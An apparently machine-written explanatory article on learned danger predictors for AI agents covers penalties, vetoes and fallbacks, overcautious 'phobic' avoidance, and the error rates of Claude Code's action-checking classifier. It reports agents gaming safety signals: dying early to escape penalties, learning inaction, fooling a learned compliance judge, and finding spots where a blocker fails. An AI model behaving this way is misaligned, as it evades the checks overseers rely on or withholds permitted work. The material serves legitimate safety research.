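# Learned danger predictors and why they make agents overcautious or miss distant harm

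## What is a danger predictor, and how does it act on an agent?

A danger predictor is a model that estimates how likely an artificial agent's current situation or next action is to end in catastrophe, meaning any outcome the system's designers have declared unacceptable, such as a crash or an irreversible deletion of files. The system uses this estimate to discourage, block or replace the agent's actions. Researchers developed the idea from 2016 on, using agents that played video games or controlled simulated robots. It is now used in everyday software. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, so that a classifier checks each proposed action by default for individual and team subscribers (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

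### The agent loop and the limits of trial and error

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a flat with a staircase. At each step, its sensors supply a state, consisting of its position, its speed and the amount of dust under the brush. A rule called the policy, usually a neural network, turns that state into an action, such as driving forward or turning left. The action changes the situation the agent observes next. In reinforcement learning, each step also yields a reward, a number that measures success, which here might be the grams of dust collected. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards, the goal Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*. One run from start to finish is called an episode.

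The agent improves its policy by trying things. A robot that bumps into a chair loses a little time and later steers around chairs. But a robot that falls down the staircase may never clean again, and no later reward makes up for the fall. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes an algorithm can recover from any error, and so can try every behaviour. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. No learning rule can guarantee a good result there without something extra, such as prior knowledge or a mentor to ask.

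Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) point out in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge and no model of its surroundings will avoid a catastrophic action only after it has tried that action or a similar one. Common exploration methods offer no protection, since they pick actions at random or treat unexplored ones optimistically, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) noted.

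A deep reinforcement learning agent, which stores what it has learned in a neural network, can forget catastrophes it no longer meets. This is a large part of why people want a separate predictor. Such agents often train on a replay buffer, a store of recent experience. Once the robot has learned to avoid the stairs, its old falls drop out of the buffer. The network keeps changing, and nothing in the data teaches it to keep avoiding the stairs. Saunders and colleagues tested this in the video game Pong, with one zone of the screen off limits. An agent that had mastered the game still tried to enter the zone about 0.012 times per episode. Removing the randomness from its choices did not help (0.079), but switching off learning cut the rate to 0.003, and doing both cut it to zero. *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that forgetting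 is still a problem. An agent with a buffer of one million steps began to lose its skill at perpendicular parking some time after the old parking data had started to leave the buffer. Human supervision is an alternative to a predictor, but people stop paying attention. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their approval prompts, while the classifier caught 89%.

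### How designers train a predictor

The standard method starts from records of past episodes, some of which ended badly. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) choose a number *k* and use it to sort the states in these records. When an episode reaches a catastrophe, the last *k* states before it go into a danger buffer and all earlier states go into a safe buffer. If the episode lasted fewer than *k* steps, every state in it counts as dangerous. For example, if the vacuum cleaner falls at step 200 and *k* is 20, the 20 states before the fall are dangerous and the 180 before those are safe.

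A neural network then trains on batches drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0. For any state, it learns to output a number between 0 and 1, which Lipton and colleagues interpret as the probability of catastrophe within *k* steps. They set *k*, the predictor's horizon, to 5 for a toy game about walking near the edge of a hill and 20 for balancing a pole on a cart. Because catastrophes are rare, the danger buffer can keep every one, so the predictor does not forget them as the agent does.

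These labels record how close a state was to a disaster, not whether it caused the disaster. If the robot made its fatal mistake 50 steps before the fall, that mistake is labeled "safe", while an ordinary patch of hallway it crossed 15 steps before the fall is labeled "dangerous". The same hallway also appears in many harmless episodes, which lower its score and partly correct the error. The mislabeled mistake gets no such correction, because states that far from a fall are never labeled dangerous. The half-and-half sampling also makes dangerous states far more common in the training batches than in real life, so the raw score tends to overstate the true probability unless someone corrects it.

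Labels can also come from other sources. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) labeled each state-action pair by whether a catastrophe occurred, which in their small grid worlds meant looking one step ahead. Saunders and colleagues used a person's decisions to intervene as labels. For language-model agents, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) used logged runs in *SafetyDrift* to estimate the chance of a violation within a set number of steps, while the classifier in Claude Code is a language model that works from written criteria.

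A second recipe does away with the fixed window. A safety critic estimates the discounted probability of future failure under a given policy. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train theirs to satisfy this equation:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if state *s* is already a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, *s′* is the next state, *a′* is the action the policy would choose there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. Danger is 1 once the catastrophe has happened, and before that it is γ times the danger expected one step later. Repeated updates spread the danger score backwards from the fall to the steps that led to it, and the score shrinks with each step back. With γ at 0.9, a fall certain to happen in five steps scores 0.59, and one certain to happen in twenty steps scores 0.12.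 The discount therefore has much the same effect as *k*.

Some designers bias the estimate on purpose. The critic in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) overestimates the probability of failure so that the agent explores more cautiously.

### Penalty, veto and fallback

A score changes nothing until designers connect it to the agent, and they do this in three ways.

A penalty reduces the reward during training in proportion to the predicted danger. A step with reward *r* counts as r − λF(s′), where F is the predictor's score for the next state and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ at 40, a score of 0.1 subtracts 4 units of reward, more than the vacuum cleaner gains by collecting a little extra dust, so the policy gradually learns to avoid the stairs. The "intrinsic fear" of Lipton and colleagues is a penalty of this kind. Because it works only through what the agent learns,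 it can't stop a half-trained robot from driving over the edge.

A veto acts at the moment of execution. The system scores the proposed action and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. The system must then do something else. Kenton and colleagues' agents tried their next-best actions in order and ended the episode if none passed. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues' human-trained blocker moved the paddle up instead.

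The score can also trigger a switch to a fallback. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains one policy to pursue only the task and another to steer the agent back to safety, and switches to the second when a violation is likely. The fallback may also be a person. Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Vetoes and fallbacks differ little, since every veto needs some replacement action, even if that is only standing still.

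Designers can combine these uses. *MESA* (2021) describes using the same safety critic either to constrain training or to filter out dangerous actions. Saunders and colleagues did both at once, blocking the action and penalizing the agent for proposing it.

### False alarms and misses

A predictor with a threshold can go wrong in two ways, shown here for the vacuum cleaner.

| | A fall would follow | No fall would follow |
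|---|---|---|
| **Score above threshold** | Correct alarm: the robot stops in time | False alarm (false positive): the robot leaves a safe floor dirty |
| **Score below threshold** | Miss (false negative): the robot falls | Correct pass: the robot keeps cleaning |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for an earlier version of its two-stage classifier. The fast first stage, which was instructed to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a second stage that reasons about whatever the first flags cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because the test included only 52 dangerous actions, all real ones from the company's own use. Saunders and colleagues instead accepted many false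 alarms to avoid misses. They started with a threshold low enough to catch everything and raised it until the agent could learn the game.

Both errors depend on the time window. Kenton and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the catastrophe happens within a stated number of steps. With a window of ten, a warning twelve steps before the fall counts as a false alarm, even though the robot's owner would have wanted it. A penalty has no threshold, so the same errors vary in size. The penalty is too large in safe states and too small in dangerous ones.

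### "This policy will fail" and "no policy can avoid failure"

A danger score may predict whether the agent will fail if it keeps following its current policy, or whether any policy could still avoid failure. These two meanings are easy to confuse.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, define the difference formally. For a policy π, let v^π(s) be 1 if π has any chance of reaching failure from state *s*, and 0 if it has none. Let v*(s) be the smallest value of v^π(s) over all policies. If v*(s) is 1, no policy can rule out failure from *s*, and the state is irrecoverable. Their example is a car one metre from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but will do so whatever anyone does. An alarm that first goes off in such a state is correct but too late to help. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019)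 gives a similar example of a toy spaceship, which in one state is intact but can no longer avoid failing, and in another can be saved by exactly one action.

The two answers can differ widely for the vacuum cleaner. If it starts a metre from the stairs and follows an untrained policy that moves at random, it will eventually fall, so v^π is 1. But it could avoid the fall by turning round and driving away, so v* is 0. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that when training data includes episodes from an early, clumsy policy, even a cautious action looks unsafe because reckless ones followed it. They reduce the problem by training the critic on episodes in which it had already filtered the actions.

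For a veto, v* is the better guide because it rules out only steps that leave no escape. But it is much harder to learn, since it depends on actions the agent may never have tried. The equation that defines it also has more than one solution. Castellano and colleagues show that a predictor that labels every state and action unsafe satisfies the equation as well as the true answer does. A discount factor below 1 makes the solution unique but the estimate less accurate. In practice, most danger predictors, including the safety critics defined in *MESA* and the classifier of Lipton and colleagues, estimate something closer to v^π, meaning what happened, or would happen, under the policies that produced their data.

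Predictors built this way tend to fail in three ways. First, they make agents overcautious, because clumsy early data, deliberate pessimism and low thresholds all make them more likely to block safe or even necessary actions. Second, they miss harm beyond their horizon. Kenton and colleagues note that their blocker stops an action just before the danger but not one that makes a catastrophe inevitable many steps later. For much the same reason, *DreamGuard* (2026), a check on language-model agents, treats harm that builds up over a long task as a separate kind of risk. Third, they become less reliable as the policy changes and leads the agent into situations the training data did not cover. In the game Road Runner, an early blocker built by Saunders and colleagues kept deaths rare until, after 16 million frames, the agent found a corner of the screen where the blocker failed to detect the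 danger.

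## What does a penalty for predicted danger do to what the agent learns?

A penalty for predicted danger changes the agent's training goal from maximizing reward to maximizing reward minus the predictor's danger scores, so an error in the predictor becomes an error in the goal. If the predictor wrongly gives a safe hallway a high danger score, a robot vacuum cleaner learns to stay out of that hallway, just as it learns to stay off the stairs. How much these errors hurt performance depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how often the best route passes through the wrongly scored places.

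### The intrinsic fear algorithm

Lipton and colleagues added their penalty to Q-learning. In this method the agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action, meaning the total future reward it can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as possible afterwards. It usually picks the action with the highest value. In a deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network supplies the estimates. Training moves the estimate for each action towards a target, which is the reward received plus the best value available in the next state:

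target = r + max Q(s′, a′)

Intrinsic fear subtracts the danger score of the next state:

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Lipton and colleagues call the predictor F the fear model and the penalty's strength λ the "fear factor". Their equation leaves out the discount factor. If the episode ends, there is no next state to value, and the target is r − λ.

The program trains both networks at the same time. At each step the agent acts, usually by taking the highest-valued action and sometimes at random, and the program stores the result. It then updates the Q-network on a random batch of past experience, using the penalized target. It also updates F on states from the danger and safe buffers. Lipton and colleagues call the predictor's horizon *k* the "fear radius".

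Lipton and colleagues found that training was more stable when they introduced the penalty gradually, raising λ linearly from zero to its full value over a set number of steps. In their toy hill game, λ reaches 40 at step 1,000, so it is 10 at step 250.

The penalty also affects states that F scores as perfectly safe. The target contains the best value of the next state, which already has later penalties subtracted. Repeated updates carry this reduction back along the path, so a hallway that leads only to a room F scores as dangerous loses value too.

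### Results in five games

Lipton and colleagues compared DQNs with and without intrinsic fear on two toy problems and three Atari games. In the Atari games, every lost life counted as a catastrophe.

| Environment | Catastrophe | Settings | Result with intrinsic fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Seeker | Falling off either end of a hill | k = 5, λ = 40 | Falls stopped within 14 runs |
| Cart-Pole | Dropping the pole or leaving the screen | k = 20 | Far better than the ordinary DQN |
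| Seaquest | Hitting a fish or running out of oxygen | k = 5, λ = 0.5 | Higher reward, similar catastrophe rate |
| Asteroids | Hitting an asteroid | k = 5, λ = 0.5 | Higher reward, fewer catastrophes |
| Freeway | A car hits the player's chicken | k = 5, λ = 0.5 | Learned to score, which the ordinary DQN never did in the time allowed |

In Adventure Seeker, the hill game, the player's position is a number between 0 and 1. Each turn the player moves 0.01 left or right, plus random noise, and earns a reward equal to the new height on the slope. The best policy is to climb to some point short of the edge and step back whenever the noise carries the player past that point. An ordinary DQN learned this quickly, but with more training it began always moving right, over the edge. Making it replay its stored catastrophes more often did not help. Lipton and colleagues concluded that remembering the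 catastrophe is not enough and that the agent needs a warning zone before it.

In Freeway, the penalty mostly helped the agent learn faster. The chicken scores only when it gets all the way across the road, which an agent exploring at random never managed. The penalty gave the agent something to learn from long before it scored its first point.

In Seaquest, the agent scored more points but died about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have reached a style of play in which the points gained were worth the lives lost, though they did not test this. The danger penalty in Seaquest was small. Even if F gives a score of 1 to all five states before a death, the penalties total only about 2.5 units of reward, in addition to whatever the agent loses by dying. Training therefore favours a risky manoeuvre if it earns more than these losses combined, so a higher score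 under a danger penalty is not evidence that the agent has become safer.

### A limit on the lost reward, and when it fails

Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much reward the penalty can cost. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an optimal policy π\* spends at most a fraction ε of its time in the danger zone. Let π̃ be the best policy for the penalized reward. Their Theorem 1 then states that

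average reward of π̃ ≥ average reward of π\* − λε

with both averages measured in the original reward, without the penalty.

To prove this, suppose π\* is run with the penalty. It loses at most λ on each step in the danger zone, so it loses at most λε per step on average. Since π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, its penalized average is at least as high as that of π\*. Removing the penalty cannot lower the average of π̃, so π̃ earns at most λε less reward per step than π\*. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 0.01, the agent gives up at most 0.005 of reward per step. If π\* never enters the danger zone, the agent gives up nothing.

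The proof accounts for danger only through the penalty that π\* incurs. For a trained predictor, ε is in effect the average score that F gives to the states π\* visits, whether or not those states are dangerous. A false alarm on a state the best policy needs therefore adds as much to ε as a correct alarm would. Low scores also add to ε, so a predictor that gives every harmless state a score of 0.1 makes ε at least 0.1.

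The premise can fail even when the predictor is perfect. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state as one from which *some* sequence of fewer than *k* steps reaches a catastrophe, even if a competent agent would never take those steps. A robot whose charger stands beside the stairs therefore enters a danger state every time it goes to charge, however carefully it drives. The same problem affects their closing example, a robot barber whose reward rises with the closeness of the shave, with catastrophe just past the best possible shave. A barber that shaves perfectly would spend much of its working time in danger states.

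The theorem's guarantee weakens as λ grows, so it is weakest for the strong penalties that designers would choose when they care most about safety. Average reward always lies between 0 and 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing once λε reaches 1. With λ at 0.5, λε never exceeds 0.5, because ε is at most 1, so the theorem always limits the loss to 0.5 or less. With λ at 40, as in Adventure Seeker, the theorem guarantees nothing once ε reaches 0.025, or one step in 40. The best policy in that game hovers near a cliff edge, where standing at 0.95 instead of 0.90 earns an extra 0.05 per turn. With λ at 40, a danger score of just 0.00125 cancels that gain.

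The theorem bounds only lost reward, not the number of catastrophes, so the Seaquest result is consistent with it.

### The harmless bridge

Suppose the vacuum cleaner works in two rooms joined by a narrow bridge over a stairwell. Rails keep the robot from falling off, but the bridge looks much like the open landing where earlier robots fell, so F scores each of the five steps needed to cross at 0.6. With λ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.3 per step and 1.5 for the whole crossing.

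The robot will take any detour that reduces its reward by less than 1.5 units. If each extra step of driving reduces the reward by 0.1, it will go up to 14 steps out of its way. If there is no detour, the penalty for a trip to the far room and back is 3 units, and the robot will leave the room dirty unless the dust there is worth more than that. With λ at 40, the penalty for a single crossing is 120.

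This kind of false alarm is hard to notice because nothing stops the robot and nobody sees a warning. The robot just seems to prefer the longer route. A veto with a threshold of 0.7 would have allowed the crossing, but a penalty applies at every score. The error also tends to last, because a robot that avoids the bridge stops producing the records of safe crossings that would correct the score.

Penalties add up over time, which distorts them further. Ten steps with a score of 0.1 add up to the same penalty as one step with a score of 1, so a long walk through slightly suspicious territory is penalized as heavily as certain disaster. This also happens when the danger is real. Suppose a path contains one risky step with a 10% chance of a fall, and the predictor looks 20 steps ahead. It correctly gives each of the 20 states leading up to that step a score of about 0.1. With λ at 0.5, the penalties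 total about 1, although penalizing the risk once would have given 0.05.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes similar behaviour in a simulated robot that plans routes across a grid and remembers bad experiences as extra penalties. When those learned penalties outweighed the others, the robot kept making long detours even though it could see the whole map and a direct route was safe. Howard calls this "phobic avoidance". Seeing better doesn't help, because the learned penalties cause the detours. Howard also shows how a robot can get stuck if it always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest fear score. If it is on a square scored 0.1 and its lowest-scored neighbour is 0.3, it moves to that neighbour. The first square is then the lowest-scored neighbour, so the robot moves back, and it repeats this forever.

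*IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) gives a general rule for how much reward an agent will sacrifice to avoid a penalty. The paper's penalty measures how far an outcome is from a preferred one, but the proofs hold for any fixed penalty with an upper limit, including a danger score that no longer changes. The reward the agent gives up is at most λ times the predicted danger it avoids. On the bridge, the robot avoids five scores of 0.6, or 3 in total, so it gives up at most 1.5 in reward.

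They also give a condition that guarantees the penalty doesn't change the best policy. In every state, the best action must beat each alternative by more than λC/(1 − γ), where C is the largest possible penalty score and γ is the discount factor. For a danger score between 0 and 1, with λ at 0.5 and γ at 0.99, the required gap is 50. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discounted rewards of an endless task add up to at most 100, so the best action would have to beat every alternative by more than half of that maximum. With λ at 40, the required gap is 4,000, which is impossible. The best policy may stay the same under a larger penalty than the condition allows, for example if all the false alarms are in places the robot has no reason to visit. But designers can't count on that without knowing where the false alarms are.

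At the other extreme, as λ grows without limit, the agent minimizes total predicted danger first and uses reward only to choose between policies with equal predicted danger. The predictor's mistakes then determine almost everything the agent does.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning, caused problems long before anyone trained danger predictors. In a 1998 case, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a bonus for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop to keep collecting the bonus.

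Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe in this respect. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state. The best policy stays the same if the added reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any other kind of addition may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment. (Rescaling all rewards by a positive factor is harmless too.)

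The formula works because each step adds the potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts that of the state it leaves, so the intermediate potentials cancel. If the final potential is zero, the discounted total of these additions is −Φ of the starting state, whatever the agent does.

The ordinary fear penalty takes reward away at every step predicted to be dangerous and never returns any, so it doesn't cancel. Suppose instead that the potential is −λF(s) and the robot crosses the bridge again, with no discounting. Stepping onto the bridge changes the potential from 0 to −0.3, which reduces the reward by 0.3. The potential stays the same for the next four steps, so the reward doesn't change. Stepping off returns the potential to 0 and adds 0.3 to the reward. The false alarm leaves the total reward unchanged, so the robot has no reason to take a detour.

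*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the best policies stay the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training, as a learned predictor's score does. In episodes that end, however, the potential must be zero in every final state.

That condition makes potential-based shaping a poor safety measure on its own. A robot about to fall has a danger score of 1 and a potential of −0.5. If the fall ends the episode, the potential returns to 0 and the robot gets back the 0.5 it lost approaching the edge. The shaping may help the robot learn sooner that falls are bad, but it can't make the best policy any more cautious than the original reward did. If the designers rewarded collecting dust but forgot to penalize breaking the robot, the best policy will still take risks near the stairs.

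The choice therefore depends on what the penalty is for. Wu and colleagues distinguish between an added signal meant as guidance and one meant as an extra requirement. If the original reward already gives the agent enough reason to avoid catastrophes, as Lipton and colleagues assume, the penalty is guidance, and changing the best policy is a defect. If the reward leaves out the harm of a catastrophe, the penalty is an extra requirement and must change the best policy to be useful, but it will also change that policy wherever the predictor is wrong.

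Most research on converting learned signals into a form that doesn't change the best policy concerns bonuses for exploring new places. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, notes that people commonly use such bonuses even though they can change the best policy. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested several conversion methods in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are very rare. One method takes back all the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode, and another shrinks them to zero before training finishes. None of the converted bonuses did better than the unconverted one. Forbes and colleagues then adjusted the bonus only where the agent's value estimates showed that it would make a worse action look better or a good one look worse. This beat the unconverted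 bonus. The same approach could in principle remove the bridge penalty, but it relies on accurate value estimates, which the agent usually lacks early in training.

### Fear thresholds, and penalties that reward an early death

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, tried a different compromise. They applied the penalty only when the predictor's score exceeded a threshold, which they varied from 0.25 to 0.95. The higher the threshold, the more closely a situation must resemble danger before the agent is penalized.

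Their test was Sidewalk, a simulated street scene in which the agent must find a goal. The agent sees only part of the scene at a time and earns reward only at the goal. If it enters the deadly area, the episode ends without any signal that something bad has happened. Sanchez and colleagues trained the predictor on 38 short image sequences of something approaching the danger and 38 of it moving elsewhere, not on the agent's own deaths. They also tested an older predictor that judged single images and always gave some penalty. The results below are averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes, with at most 150 steps per episode.

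| Agent | Episode length (steps) | Penalty per episode | Task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Single-image fear | 60.8 ± 18.5 | −29.6 ± 9.1 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Threshold 0.25 | 128.7 ± 9.1 | −6.2 ± 1.3 | 0.001 ± 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Threshold 0.60 | 135.4 ± 10.9 | −3.6 ± 3.8 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.026 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 108.0 ± 6.5 | −9.5 ± 4.5 | 0.001 ± 0.003 | 0.082 |

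Sanchez and colleagues compare the low-threshold agent to a person with generalized anxiety disorder. They cite a theory that people with the disorder store irrelevant features of a threat as well as the relevant ones, and so believe they are always at risk. In one run with a threshold of 0.25, the agent moved to a place with no penalty and avoided anything that looked dangerous. They conclude that a low threshold keeps the agent safer but limits what it can do, while a high threshold lets it take more risks and find the goal more often.

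The results only weakly support this. Task reward was close to zero in every condition, and the spread was larger than the average, so we can't tell from the table which threshold is best for finding the goal. The task was solvable, since an earlier method that started from a known good policy scored 0.769. Episode length is somewhat more informative. Agents with thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60 lasted about 14 and 20 steps longer than the agent with no fear, which fits the idea that fear kept them away from the deadly area. But episodes were longest at 0.60, even though one would expect the most caution at 0.25. The comparison with anxiety is a loose analogy because the study didn't measure human behaviour.

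The clearest result is the failure of the single-image predictor, whose agent died in about half the time it took the agent with no fear. The penalty averaged about 0.49 per step, so an agent that survived all 150 steps would have lost about 73 units, while even the earlier method's best run earned only 0.82 from the task. Under those rewards, the agent does best by ending the episode quickly, which it can do by dying. Sanchez and colleagues describe the constant penalty as a living cost.

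This can happen with any danger penalty in a task that the agent can end early. Wu and colleagues point out that a constant penalty makes no difference in a task that never ends, because every policy incurs the same total. In a task that can end, it favours policies that end it sooner. The target used by Lipton and colleagues has the same weakness. A fatal step incurs a penalty of λ once, while each step through a region scored 0.6 incurs 0.6λ. Two such steps leave the agent worse off than dying would have, unless the task's rewards make up the difference.

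*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a robot arm trained to reach a goal without hitting pillars. The arm lost a little reward at every step, to discourage long detours. In early runs where a collision ended the episode, the policy without extra guidance ended up colliding 100% of the time. The paper treats this as a failure to learn, but colliding also let the arm avoid further step penalties, which may have contributed.

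An agent may learn to do nothing if that avoids the penalty. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap". With a penalty and no reward for finishing the task, success fell to zero in every training run. The paper's remedy combines the penalty with a reward for the outcome, credit for meeting the rules, and a few demonstrations of how to do the task within them. It also warns against using a learned model to judge whether the agent has complied, because the agent can learn to fool the model. A danger predictor used as a penalty has the same weakness, because the penalty shrinks whenever the predicted danger falls, even if the actual danger doesn't.

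### Choosing the strength of the penalty

Designers might raise λ to reduce catastrophes. *CSPO* (2026) notes that penalty methods often need large weights, which differ from problem to problem and can make training noisy and behaviour overly conservative.

For language-model agents, a larger penalty may have almost no effect. Developers often train these agents with GRPO, a method that runs the agent several times on the same task and grades each attempt by taking its reward, subtracting the group's average, and dividing by the group's spread. Suppose one attempt in eight causes harm and receives −P, while the others receive 0. The harmful attempt gets a grade of about −2.65 and each of the others about +0.38, whether P is 10 or 10,000. *TAP* (2026) reports a test in which the agent could check for danger before acting. Multiplying the negative rewards by 4 or 8 did not make it check more,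 and most episodes in risky settings still ended in a violation. In groups where nothing went wrong, the size of the penalty made no difference, and training kept pushing the agent to skip the check.

A third option is to let the training process set λ. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car a fear score that combines the predicted chance of a violation with the predictor's own uncertainty. They set a limit on average fear. λ rises when fear exceeds the limit and drops when fear falls below it, and a lower λ lets the car drive less cautiously.

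The researchers tested the system, called SAGE, on 100 driving scenarios built from recordings by the self-driving car company Waymo. They compared it with an ordinary agent and with FNI-RL, an older method that also learns a fear signal. In normal traffic, the ordinary agent crashed in 21.2% of scenarios, FNI-RL in 12.4% and SAGE in 8.8%. When other cars drove aggressively, the rates were 43.8%, 29.0% and 13.2%. The agents with fear signals crashed less without driving very slowly. In normal traffic, SAGE's average speed was only about 5% lower than the ordinary agent's, and it completed more of its routes.

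These are the best results for learned fear among the experiments described here, but they can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because SAGE also handed control to an expert driver when fear was high and then learned from the expert's actions. Hu and colleagues warn that the fear score may be wrong when sensors fail or situations are very unusual, and that expert takeovers may make early training more conservative.

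The automatic adjustment also works only if the predictor is roughly right. If false alarms keep the fear score above the budget wherever the car goes, no way of driving can meet the budget. λ then keeps rising, and the predictor's errors come to determine the car's route almost entirely.

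## How does a veto work, and what can it guarantee?

A veto stops a dangerous action just before the agent carries it out, so unlike a penalty, it can protect the agent even while its policy is still random. In two simple video games, a learned veto prevented every catastrophe. But the mathematical guarantees limit the chance of catastrophe only if the danger scores are accurate, the agent starts somewhere safe, and at least one safe action always passes the check.

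### The veto loop

At each step, the agent proposes an action and the predictor scores it. If the score is above the threshold, the system either substitutes a different action or rejects the proposal and makes the agent choose again. The agent then observes the result.

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner is near the stairs and the threshold is 0.05. It proposes driving forward, which scores 0.4. The system could substitute a fixed action, such as reversing, or reject the proposal and wait for another. If the robot then proposes turning left, which scores 0.03, the system allows it.

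A veto works best with a predictor that scores actions as well as states. At the edge of the stairs, driving forward and reversing have different consequences, but a predictor that scores only the current state can't distinguish them. *Recovery RL* points out that a system with such a predictor can't respond until the agent reaches an unsafe state.

### A blocker that imitates a person

Saunders and colleagues built their veto by training a neural network, called the Blocker, to imitate a person. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked any catastrophic action. The system stored each screen image, the proposed action and whether the researcher had blocked it. The Blocker then learned to predict the researcher's decisions. Once it was accurate enough, it replaced the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

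In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen, and the Blocker always replaced a blocked action with "up". In Space Invaders, it was shooting the agent's own defensive barriers, and the Blocker kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the method was action pruning, in which the agent received a penalty for a blocked action and had to choose again until an action passed.

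The person's blocking also affected which examples the network could learn from. After the person stopped the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that collecting enough examples this way would take 70 hours. They solved this by starting some episodes in the middle or on the right of the screen.

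With oversight, the agents had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. Agents without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Saunders and colleagues also trained comparison agents that were penalized for catastrophes but no longer blocked after the initial human oversight. In Pong, the penalty was larger than the highest total reward an agent could earn, so entering the zone could never be worthwhile. Even so, the catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three games. The main cause in Pong was the forgetting described earlier. Long after an agent had mastered the game, the probability its policy gave to a catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion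 and three in ten. The Blocker was a separate network that had finished training, so it did not forget along with the agent. The comparison is less fair in Space Invaders, where the learning method reduced every reward to +1 or −1, which made a large penalty impossible.

Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose catastrophes that were easy to block because a different action at the last moment could prevent them. Losing a point in Pong often results from an error hundreds of frames earlier, which a last-moment veto can't undo. Even with the easier catastrophes, the Blocker reduced deaths in Road Runner but didn't eliminate them.

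### What the agent learns from a veto

A veto can interfere with the agent's training. Suppose a robot proposes driving forward down a staircase and the system makes it reverse instead. If the training record lists only the reversal and the resulting backward movement, the robot learns something about reversing but nothing about its own proposal, so it may keep proposing to drive down the stairs indefinitely.

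*Recovery RL* solves this by recording the proposed action with the result of the executed one. If the robot proposes to go forward but is moved back, the record pairs "forward" with the result of moving back, and the robot learns that proposing to go forward there is unproductive. In a simulated task where a robot had to lift one block without toppling others, the agent rarely succeeded without this relabelling. The penalty that Saunders and colleagues gave for each blocked proposal serves the same purpose.

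*RECREG* (2026), which trains a task policy and a backup policy together, describes what can happen if the veto wrongly lets unsafe actions through early in training. The agent may learn that these actions bring high rewards and get stuck proposing them unless the designers add a correction.

A veto that acts only at the last moment can also make an agent oscillate at the edge of the safe region, according to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For example, the robot drives towards the stairs, the veto moves it back a step, and it drives forward again, so it never falls but gets little cleaning done.

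### Action masking and its guarantee

Srinivasan and colleagues remove dangerous actions from the policy's options before it chooses. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, Q(s, a) the safety critic's score, and ε the threshold. The masked policy is

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The symbol ∝ means that the remaining probabilities are scaled up until they add to 1. Suppose the robot would drive forward with probability 0.6, turn left with probability 0.3 and stop with probability 0.1. The critic scores these actions at 0.4, 0.03 and 0.01. If ε is 0.05, the mask removes "forward", so the robot turns left with probability 0.75 and stops with probability 0.25.

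The critic follows the equation given earlier, except that the next action *a′* now comes from the masked policy. It therefore estimates how dangerous an action is when the veto also applies to later actions. The critic and the mask depend on each other, so the program improves them together. It does this in an environment where failures are acceptable, such as a simulator. The agent then learns a new task with the mask in place.

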